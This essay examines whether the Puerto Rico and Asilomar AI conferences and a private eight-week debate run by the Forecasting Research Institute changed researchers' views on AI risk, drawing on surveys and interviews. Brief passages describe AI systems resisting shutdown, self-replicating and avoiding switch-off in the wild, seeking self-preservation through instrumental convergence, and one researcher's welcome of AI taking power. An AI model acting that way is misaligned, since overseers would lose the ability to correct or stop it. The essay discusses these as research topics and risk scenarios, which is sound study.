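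University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) explains the committee's united front partly by the chair's voice carrying more weight than any other member's. As chair, Greenspan also spoke first in the policy discussion. In one model that Iaryczower and colleagues describe, an adviser who speaks second copies the first and ignores what she knows, because contradicting him would make her look less competent. The same could happen at a scientific meeting if a Turing Award winner gives his forecast before the postdocs give theirs.

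Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that there was almost no strategic conformity on the committee before 1993, which seems to contradict Roos. But their model assumes that members care only about their reputation with outsiders, so it would not account for a member who kept quiet to stay on good terms with Greenspan.

Conferences add pressures that a central bank doesn't have. Tallinn and Musk, who were funding much of this work, attended both the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences. A researcher who hoped for some of their money had a reason to sound interested in the problem, or at least not to dismiss it. Guests may also want an invitation to the next meeting, and may not expect one if they keep telling the hosts that they are wasting their time. These are inferences from incentives, and outsiders can't check whether anyone acted on those incentives because the conversations were confidential.

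Organizers could reduce some of this pressure by collecting anonymous written forecasts before anyone speaks, since writing an answer down helped Deutsch and Gerard's students stick to it. But this might also make people slower to accept good arguments.

### What carries over to a scientific conference

The committee and a scientific conference probably differ most in whose opinion the speakers worry about. A member of the Federal Reserve's committee might worry about politicians, financial markets and future employers, none of whom were in the room. For an AI researcher, many of the people whose opinion matters most are other AI researchers, who review papers, sit on hiring committees and decide on grants. A closed conference excludes reporters but includes these researchers. It should therefore help most when a guest mainly fears the press or colleagues who aren't attending, and least when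 she fears the other guests.

Privacy changes whom people are tempted to please, so a private remark is not necessarily more honest than a public one. A skeptic may humor hosts who worry about AI risk, just as a worried guest could play down her fears to please skeptical hosts.

The committee also had to set an interest rate eight times a year, and its members had to keep working together. Guests at a conference that makes no binding decisions are under less pressure to agree, and those who expect never to see most of the others again can more easily be blunt. But they also have less reason to prepare, and the group can leave a disagreement unresolved without consequences. Guests at Asilomar were still under some pressure to agree, because they were working on a set of principles that they could later sign in public.

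The Federal Reserve published its committee's transcripts only after five years, yet members still seem to have changed how they spoke. A careless remark at a conference could be on social media within the hour, so fear of exposure might have a larger effect there. But a promise of confidentiality may not reassure people much if they doubt it will hold. The committee members had wrongly believed that their words would not be preserved, and conference guests have to trust a hundred or so other people, any of whom could talk to a reporter.

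Confidentiality could also affect who attends, which the Federal Reserve studies could not have detected because the members they studied had to attend whatever the rules were. An invited researcher can decline. If confidentiality persuades a well-known skeptic to come, that could matter more than any change in what she says there. All of these studies measured what people said, which is at best a step toward changing beliefs, and none measured whether anyone's beliefs changed.

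A meeting can be partly open and partly closed. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee came to spend one day in free debate and a second day reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues recommend this arrangement because members still have a reason to prepare their case but can first try out ideas without a public record. The Future of Life Institute's mixture of published talks and confidential conversations was similar, except that its speakers could refuse publication, so a speaker with a weak argument had less to fear than a member of the Bank's committee would.

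## What the two conferences changed among the researchers who came

The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences could have changed what researchers believed about AI or what they thought their colleagues believed. Claims that the meetings won over the field tend to confuse the two. There is some evidence that Asilomar changed how researchers saw each other's views, but much weaker evidence that either meeting changed anyone's beliefs about AI. The best-known reversal by a guest came six years after Asilomar.

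### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The postdoc and the professor in the Asilomar story, who each hid the same interest in AI safety, are an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but each thinks the others reject it. This can last a long time because each member takes the others' silence for disapproval and stays silent too.

Suppose that 12 of the 20 researchers in a department think safety work is worth doing, but each will say so only if she believes at least half of her colleagues agree. Nobody has ever raised the subject, so each of the 12 assumes she is nearly alone and keeps quiet. Persuading a thirteenth wouldn't help, because she would keep quiet too. A secret ballot showing 12 votes in favor would let them all speak up without changing anyone's mind about AI.

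Stuart Russell thought something similar was happening among senior AI researchers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015) quotes him on colleagues who had never voiced concern in public but were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". He didn't say how many there were, and some may have been humoring him, since he was trying to interest them in the problem.

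Telling people the truth privately may not be enough to end pluralistic ignorance, because it doesn't make the truth common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had sent every guest at Asilomar a private letter saying that most of the others valued safety research, each guest would have known this, but none would have known that the others had received the letter. A professor who wanted to hire someone to work on safety might still have expected the hiring committee to object. Its members might even have voted against a candidate they all privately approved of, because each wrongly expected the others to disapprove. If they had all sat in a room where a respected speaker praised the work and the audience applauded, each would have known that the others had heard it too.

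According to Scott Alexander's account on Slate Star Codex, something like this happened at Asilomar. The story of the postdoc and the professor came from a talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research, one of the best received of the conference. Prestigious researchers, many of them publicly skeptical about superintelligence, heard other prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and heard the audience applaud. Alexander called the conference in part "a coming-out party for AI safety research".

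The broad agenda had also drawn skeptics, which made the applause more informative. An audience of only people worried about superintelligence would have clapped for that talk whatever the rest of the field thought.

But Alexander doubted that the applause proved much. He wrote that the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued the research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Since knowledge has to be true, he is strictly describing a shared belief that may be mistaken. Applause can easily produce such a belief. Suppose 95% of those who agree with a speaker clap, and 70% of those who disagree clap out of politeness. If half the room agrees, about 83% of it claps. If only a fifth agrees, 75% claps, and nobody in the audience would hear the difference.

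A conference could therefore replace one kind of pluralistic ignorance with another. Researchers who took the risk seriously might learn that others shared their concern, while skeptics came to think they were alone in their doubts. If the skeptics then kept quiet, the field would look more united than it was.

Some of the agreement was probably real, because it didn't require much. In his 2015 post, Alexander argued that the two sides were already saying nearly the same thing: a few bright people should start on the problem, and nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. He quoted Yann LeCun, whom he considered probably the most vocal skeptic, as saying that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for precautionary measures and guidelines. LeCun could have applauded the talk on the taboo without changing his mind. Alexander thought the two sides still disagreed about whether researchers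 could wait until the problem appeared, or needed to prepare in advance because AI might improve too quickly.

Alexander is only one witness, and he was not neutral. He had been interested in AI risk since about 2007 and thought the conference had been "wildly successful" at making the subject normal. A better test would have been to survey the guests anonymously, before and after the conference, about what they believed and what they thought the other guests believed.

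### The grants that followed Puerto Rico

Money can also make a subject respectable, and its effect lasts longer than that of applause. After Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grants program, which the Open Philanthropy Project also funded, according to Conn. About one in eight applicants succeeded in the first round, and the average grant was about $190,000 per team. A professor with a grant of that size can show her department that the work attracts funding, and a student can join her project without having to explain his views on extinction.

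The money also reached people who had probably not attended the first meeting. Conn lists 25 people who gave grant-winner talks at the workshop before the Asilomar conference, and only 11 of them are named in the caption to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 group photograph. The other 14 include Percy Liang of Stanford and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, both established AI researchers. The talks covered how machines might learn human values and how to prove that software behaves as intended, keep control of a system, and govern AI.

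It is harder to tell how much of this the conference caused. Musk was already worried about AI in August 2014, when he compared it to nuclear weapons in a tweet that also recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book may have motivated him to give more than the conference did. The conference gave him an occasion to donate and brought him together with researchers who could use the money. It may have done the same for Open Philanthropy. One guest, Howie Lempel, was working on Open Philanthropy's investigation of global catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

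Some of the research discussed by 2017 was relevant to the objection that nobody could study the problem yet. Slate Star Codex describes a proposal in which an AI system treats its reward as evidence about what people want rather than as the goal itself. Such a system might have no reason to resist being switched off.

In an invented example, a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing her 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot waits, and its owner knows what the action would do, she will allow it if it would help her and switch the robot off if it would harm her. Waiting is then worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so a robot that wants what is good for its owner should not stop her from switching it off. The argument fails if the robot is certain of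 what she wants, or if she is often wrong about it herself.

Alexander reports that the technical people at Asilomar thought this was possible but would mean rebuilding reinforcement learning (training by reward) from the ground up. He took this as a reason to start early. Michael Littman, who had compared such work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars, could have taken it as a sign that the eventual systems would look nothing like the ones in the proposal. Still, researchers now had a specific technical idea to argue about.

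### What became of the guests' own views

Very few guests left a public record of their views from before the conferences to the present. Most who did are famous, and they may be unusual in other ways. Little-known guests, whom nobody was quoting in 2015, might have been easier to persuade.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attended both the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences. In Puerto Rico, he spoke on the first morning and sat on the human-level AI panel the next day. In his 2015 talk, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he saw a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of those present. He said such systems "will not be under our control" and that making "superintelligent slaves" would create superintelligent adversaries. He wanted social, legal and political mechanisms to make the change go well, but he thought ordinary humans would inevitably become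 less important.

Ten years later Sutton still thought so. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that power would inevitably pass from humans to digital intelligences, and he encouraged people to view this positively. He agrees with worried researchers about much of what could happen but disagrees with many of them about how bad it would be. Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive sooner would not change his mind, because he already expects it. His disagreement is about values, and the public record doesn't show how, if at all, the conferences affected his view.

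LeCun and Yoshua Bengio make a clearer comparison. Conn lists both on the same Asilomar panel about human-level AI, and neither appears in the caption to the Puerto Rico photograph. Before Asilomar they seem to have held similar views, at least about timing. In the statement that Slate Star Codex quotes, LeCun cited Bengio for the point that "we have quite a bit of time". At the Munk Debate in June 2023, Bengio argued that AI research posed an existential threat and LeCun argued that it didn't.

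Neither Yann LeCun nor Andrew Ng, both skeptics at Asilomar, became a public advocate of the other side after the conference. LeCun has kept his view, telling *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." About a year later he left Meta to work on a different kind of AI, because he did not think language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Ng said in 2023 that he could not see how AI would cause human extinction.

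Other guests were worried before they arrived. Paul Christiano, who later became one of the best-known AI safety researchers, attended both conferences, the first as a PhD student who blogged about AI and philanthropy. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The word "now" suggests he had become more worried, but he was not a skeptic to begin with, so his case is not evidence that closed meetings persuade skeptics.

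*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may cause concern, in which case a weekend at Asilomar should make attendees more worried. But people who are already concerned may also read more about it. LeCun had heard the arguments many times and remained unconvinced, so exposure does not persuade everyone.

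### Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

In essays and interviews since 2023, Bengio has said that he knew the arguments about catastrophic risk for years without taking them to heart. He thought human-level AI was probably decades away or more. He has also said that researchers want to feel good about their work, so they are tempted to avoid thinking about whether it is dangerous. He began to take the arguments to heart after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had mastered language much sooner than he expected.

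This fits the view LeCun attributed to him in 2015. If Bengio wasn't worried because he thought there was plenty of time, then his position depended on a forecast, which ChatGPT changed. The arguments also mattered, because someone who had never heard them might have seen only an impressive chatbot. But he had heard them long before he acted on them. His account gives little support to the idea that he needed a private setting to change his mind, because the obstacle he describes was his own discomfort, which confidentiality does not remove.

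Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, is not named in either conference's program or in either caption. He reversed his position within months of Bengio. In May 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. Like Bengio, he was impressed by the new language models. He also drew an argument from his own research. Many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share the numbers that store what they learned, which human brains can't do. He had begun to suspect that this made digital intelligence better than biological intelligence.

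Setting did affect what Hinton said publicly. He changed his mind while working at Google, then left that spring, explaining that he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how his words affected the company.

In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton both signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. Neither has given up that position since. Hinton said in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs.

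Bengio, who attended Asilomar, and Hinton, who attended neither conference, changed their minds at about the same time, and both cited the performance of new models. That performance is the most likely explanation for both changes. Two people are too few to rule out some influence from Asilomar, and Bengio may not remember or recognize everything that influenced him. The conference might also have made him more likely to sign FLI's open letter in March 2023, since he already knew people there. The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Hinton did not sign it. This link to the conference is a guess, and Bengio might well have signed anyway.

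The models' performance wasn't enough by itself either. LeCun saw the same systems and concluded that they lacked most of what intelligence requires. People who expected language models to lead to human-level AI had reason to shorten their forecasts when the models improved. LeCun had much less reason to, because he thought language models were a dead end.

### Surveys of the wider field

The conferences might have influenced the field as a whole even if they did not convert famous skeptics. Surveys show growing support for safety research. Katja Grace, who attended both conferences, led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, published in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The results of Grace's 2024 survey came out only in September 2026, and Portfolio's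 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarizes them.

| Survey | Researchers invited | Share wanting more priority for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors of 2015 papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 47% |
| 2019 | Authors of 2018 papers at the same two conferences, and some people who had taken part in 2016 | 68% |
| December 2024 | Authors of 2023 papers at six leading conferences and journals | 72% |

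Asilomar took place between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, but it may not have contributed to the rise from 47% to 68%, because Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of AI safety. In 2016 it meant research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI rather than improving what AI can do, and one of the examples was research on long-term existential risks. In 2019 it meant making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". A researcher who cared only about making self-driving cars brake in time could easily support that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may explain the difference.

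Other answers in the 2019 survey suggest that many respondents had everyday problems in mind, so someone could want much more safety research and still be an AI risk skeptic. The five issues they rated most important for the next ten years included bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles and data privacy. They rated "value alignment", meaning AI systems that are safe and share human values, as less important than the American public did.

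The 2016 and 2019 samples overlapped only in part, and Zhang and colleagues compare their overall percentages, which do not show whether any individual changed their mind. In 2019, 17% of those invited answered at least part of the survey. They were more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities, and their work had fewer citations.

Asilomar was also too small to account directly for most of the 21-point rise. Even if all of its roughly 150 guests had been among the 3,030 researchers Zhang and colleagues invited, and the conference had turned every one from a no into a yes, the share in favor would have risen by only about 5 percentage points. Many of the guests were economists, lawyers or investors who would not have been on the list. Any larger effect would have had to spread through the guests' students, papers and grants, which is possible, but the surveys did not track it.

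The effect of the Puerto Rico conference is even harder to assess, because the 2016 survey came more than a year later and has no earlier result to compare with. Bostrom's book had come out the year before the conference, and may already have persuaded some guests. In March 2016, between the two conferences, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and thousands of researchers who had never heard of FLI saw that result. FLI also chose whom to invite, and the researchers who accepted may already have been warming to the subject. To separate a conference's effect from these other factors, its organizers would have to survey everyone they invited and compare the people who came with similar people who didn't, or, better, choose some of the guests by lottery.

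Grace's surveys are some evidence that the conferences did not have a large effect on forecasts. Respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, the estimate moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey, a period that included Asilomar. It fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after a year that included the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in 2024. This pattern matches Bengio's and Hinton's accounts of what changed their views. The conferences could still have changed how researchers thought about the dangers of such machines.

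Extinction is no longer a fringe concern among AI researchers. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. About a quarter put it at 25% or more. The survey analyzed responses from 1,580 people, had a response rate of about 10%, and probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

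Respondents disagreed about which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster than at present, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Those answers are compatible with taking existential risk seriously, because a person can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still think first of disinformation when asked what worries them.

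A more recent poll is too small to show whether opinion has shifted since. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports, apparently from the same poll, that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. Even a random sample of that size could be off by about 10 percentage points.

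The intelligence explosion has become a much more respectable subject since the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the session on it asked whether it was "science or fiction". For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees were not a random sample, but 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They still disagreed about how soon it might happen, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading AI companies.

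## What happens when skeptics and worried experts argue at length in private

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions, had 11 skeptics and 11 worried experts argue about AI risk in private for eight weeks. FRI measured their beliefs about the risk before and after, and neither side's changed much.

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Most of the details are in their longer 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. One of the researchers, Philip Tetlock, had also run the 1989 experiment on people who expected to defend their opinions.

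### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants had incentives to write persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

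In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that policy debates already depend on forecasts that people rarely state. FRI wanted to compare the experts' forecasts with those of people with a record of accurate forecasting, though he said both might be wrong. Most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from questions about the next two years, so nobody knows how accurate their forecasts for 2100 are.

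Some readers thought the tournament had not given the arguments for AI risk a fair chance. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suggested that many participants had barely encountered those arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. He quoted Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. If they were right, a longer argument with better-informed people should have brought the two sides closer. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test this.

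### Eight weeks of argument

FRI chose skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, explained themselves well, and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and only two were domain experts. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, recommended many of them.

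This selection made persuasion harder. The skeptics had already sat through one tournament designed to change minds and had come out of it unconvinced.

The participants argued mainly on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views before looking for the source of their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange turned combative. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

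The skeptics also got extra instruction in the other side's case. FRI asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Any bias in the format would therefore have been toward making the skeptics more worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues refer to the participants only by invented names, which removed most of the public embarrassment of changing one's mind. Participants still faced some social pressure, because the others could read the forum and FRI recorded the calls.

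### How far the two sides moved

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
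| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 167 times as high at the end. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another skeptic's estimate rose only because the initial one contained a typo. In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

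Six of the worried participants became less worried, but their explanations don't show that the skeptics won the argument. Three said it was because governments or the public had begun to take the danger more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and regulators were starting to respond. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth had shifted some probability to outcomes in which AI takes over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most half of these changes could have come mainly from the discussions.

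Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's views largely matched what the other group had written. The worried participants knew, for example, that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. But a person can know an argument well enough to summarize it without feeling its force, as Yoshua Bengio says he did for years. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

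The two groups were closer on some other questions than in their headline numbers. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

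They differed most about how quickly change would follow. Asked in the survey when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what had happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species appeared.

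Some of the skeptics also objected to the label. One, whom the report calls Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. It would be a mistake to hold a meeting only to raise such a person's estimate.

The result fits what happens in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner, and personal conflicts were generally minor. But these scholars had all finished their projects, and the worst quarrels may have ended other projects early. They could also test their competing predictions with experiments, which isn't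 possible for predictions about the year 2100.

The FRI project is good evidence that time, privacy and mutual understanding are not enough to make these two groups agree. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of privacy, because FRI did not have a similar group argue in public. The participants might have changed their views even less in front of an audience, or an audience might have made no difference, since forecasters who pride themselves on revising their estimates may find it little embarrassment to do so publicly.

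The skeptics also weren't much like Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng. A machine learning researcher who is skeptical for technical reasons might respond better to another machine learning researcher, or might be even harder to persuade. The participants didn't spend a weekend together in person, either. The Forecasting Research Institute lists spending time together in person among the changes that might make a future project more successful, so it doesn't regard this project as conclusive about private meetings.

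Much of what they discussed was already public. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It traces most of the dispute to different forecasts and different ideas about intelligence and control, and relatively little to moral values, and it interprets the FRI project the same way. Richard Sutton, who expects AI to take over and welcomes it, is an exception. If podcast listeners can learn much the same reasons for the disagreement, the skeptics probably weren't holding back an argument they would make only in private.

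### What would narrow the gap

Since the participants couldn't settle the question itself, FRI asked them to look for cruxes that would have answers by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI collected forecasts on the most promising.

For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. A good crux has a real chance of happening and would change the estimated risk if it did. An alien landing might change everyone's view of the future, but it is a poor crux because nobody expects it.

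The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every worried participant, for a total of 121 pairs. They illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (worried).

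| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a single chance by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean:

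√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of 0.285/1.285 ≈ 22.2%

The expected gap in 2030 is then the average of the two possible gaps, weighted by how likely each is:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied it to the original gap, which would explain the small difference. Either way, one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

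Even that twentieth comes entirely from Blake's greater confidence that the test will find nothing. The gap shrinks only if testers don't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find them, the gap grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as before the test. By Blake's, it is 20.9.

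There are reasons not to read too much into the 5% figure. No single question about the next few years could settle much about 2100. FRI also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which could change their views more than any one event would. And the 22 participants may have missed a better question.

The questions that mattered most to each group were about whether other people's estimates would change. If the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, said their own estimates had halved, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic's would not change.

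Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably happens because people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new information, rather than because they conform. That suggests skeptics are most likely to be persuaded by someone from their own side who has changed their mind. Bengio's and Hinton's reversals may therefore have impressed machine learning researchers more than they impressed superforecasters.

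### Why skeptics asked for demonstrations

The skeptics said real events would persuade them more than theory. Gus objected to risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence", and several others pointed out how many steps lie between a misbehaving AI system and extinction. If an argument has six steps and each is 70% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only about 12% likely. The worried participants were more willing to trust long arguments. They could also apply the same reasoning to survival, which they thought would need many things to go right.

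A demonstration can remove doubt about several steps in an argument at once. The median skeptic said their risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities in the METR question, and to 1.3% if AI caused two deadly events by 2030, the second worse than the first. But they considered both very unlikely, which follows from their starting estimate. Someone at 0.1% can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

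A laboratory demonstration is a weak test if everyone already expects it. One candidate crux was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing "instrumental convergence", a tendency to seek things like resources and self-preservation whatever their final goal. The median person in each group said such publications would make no difference. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show the tendency, and a worried participant thought it would not be very difficult to demonstrate.

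Impressive performance alone may not change skeptics' minds either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that one of its systems had reached the gold-medal standard, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. But in 2023 the median skeptic saw no value in a question about AI solving new mathematical problems as a guide to the risk, so a skeptic could be badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and stay just as unworried.

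The skeptics were also predicting how they themselves would react, and such predictions can be wrong. When a dangerous ability appears, there is usually room to argue about what it means. One skeptic, called James, said in advance that a positive result on the METR question might show the abilities only in a very weak form, and would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some worried participants said they would find the same result reassuring, because it would mean testers had caught the problem in time.

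The surveys of AI researchers described earlier show rising concern about extinction, which is consistent with events persuading people. But each survey had a different set of respondents, and the latest took place in December 2024, too early to capture skeptics' reactions to AI developments in 2025 or 2026. The most direct check would be for FRI to ask the same 11 skeptics its original question again.

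### Interviews and a survey of AI researchers

Most of FRI's skeptics were not AI researchers. Two other projects put the arguments to people who were, though for much less time.

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time, presenting the standard arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and asking what they thought. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred material written for them by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This finding is useful for choosing a speaker, but it doesn't show that the material researchers prefer persuades them.

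Severin Field, who wrote that paper, used 42 of Gates's interviews to design a survey. He had a language model pull out the main objections, then turned the most common into nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of those were academics, and 9% worked on AI safety.

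Participants rated the nine statements from 1 to 5, read a short passage, and rated them again. The survey software assigned each person one of four passages at random:

- an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell
- part of Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns about several technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
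- a *WIRED* article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction and served as the comparison

People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Russell's passage the most convincing, yet no passage clearly changed more minds than the others. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so it would be surprising if it reversed an opinion someone had held for years.

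Some of the written comments sound like FRI's skeptics. One participant complained that the passage contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

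FRI's project is a harder test of the same idea, and the results gave the idea little support. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the worried side's case, but their views barely changed. Lack of knowledge may still explain why some machine learning researchers are unconcerned, since many have never spent even one hour on the subject.

Before reading anything, 77% of Field's participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A host who invited those researchers to a private meeting would not need to convince them that the subject deserves attention, and might waste time trying to convince them of a specific probability of catastrophe.

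## What public debates do to the debaters and to the audience

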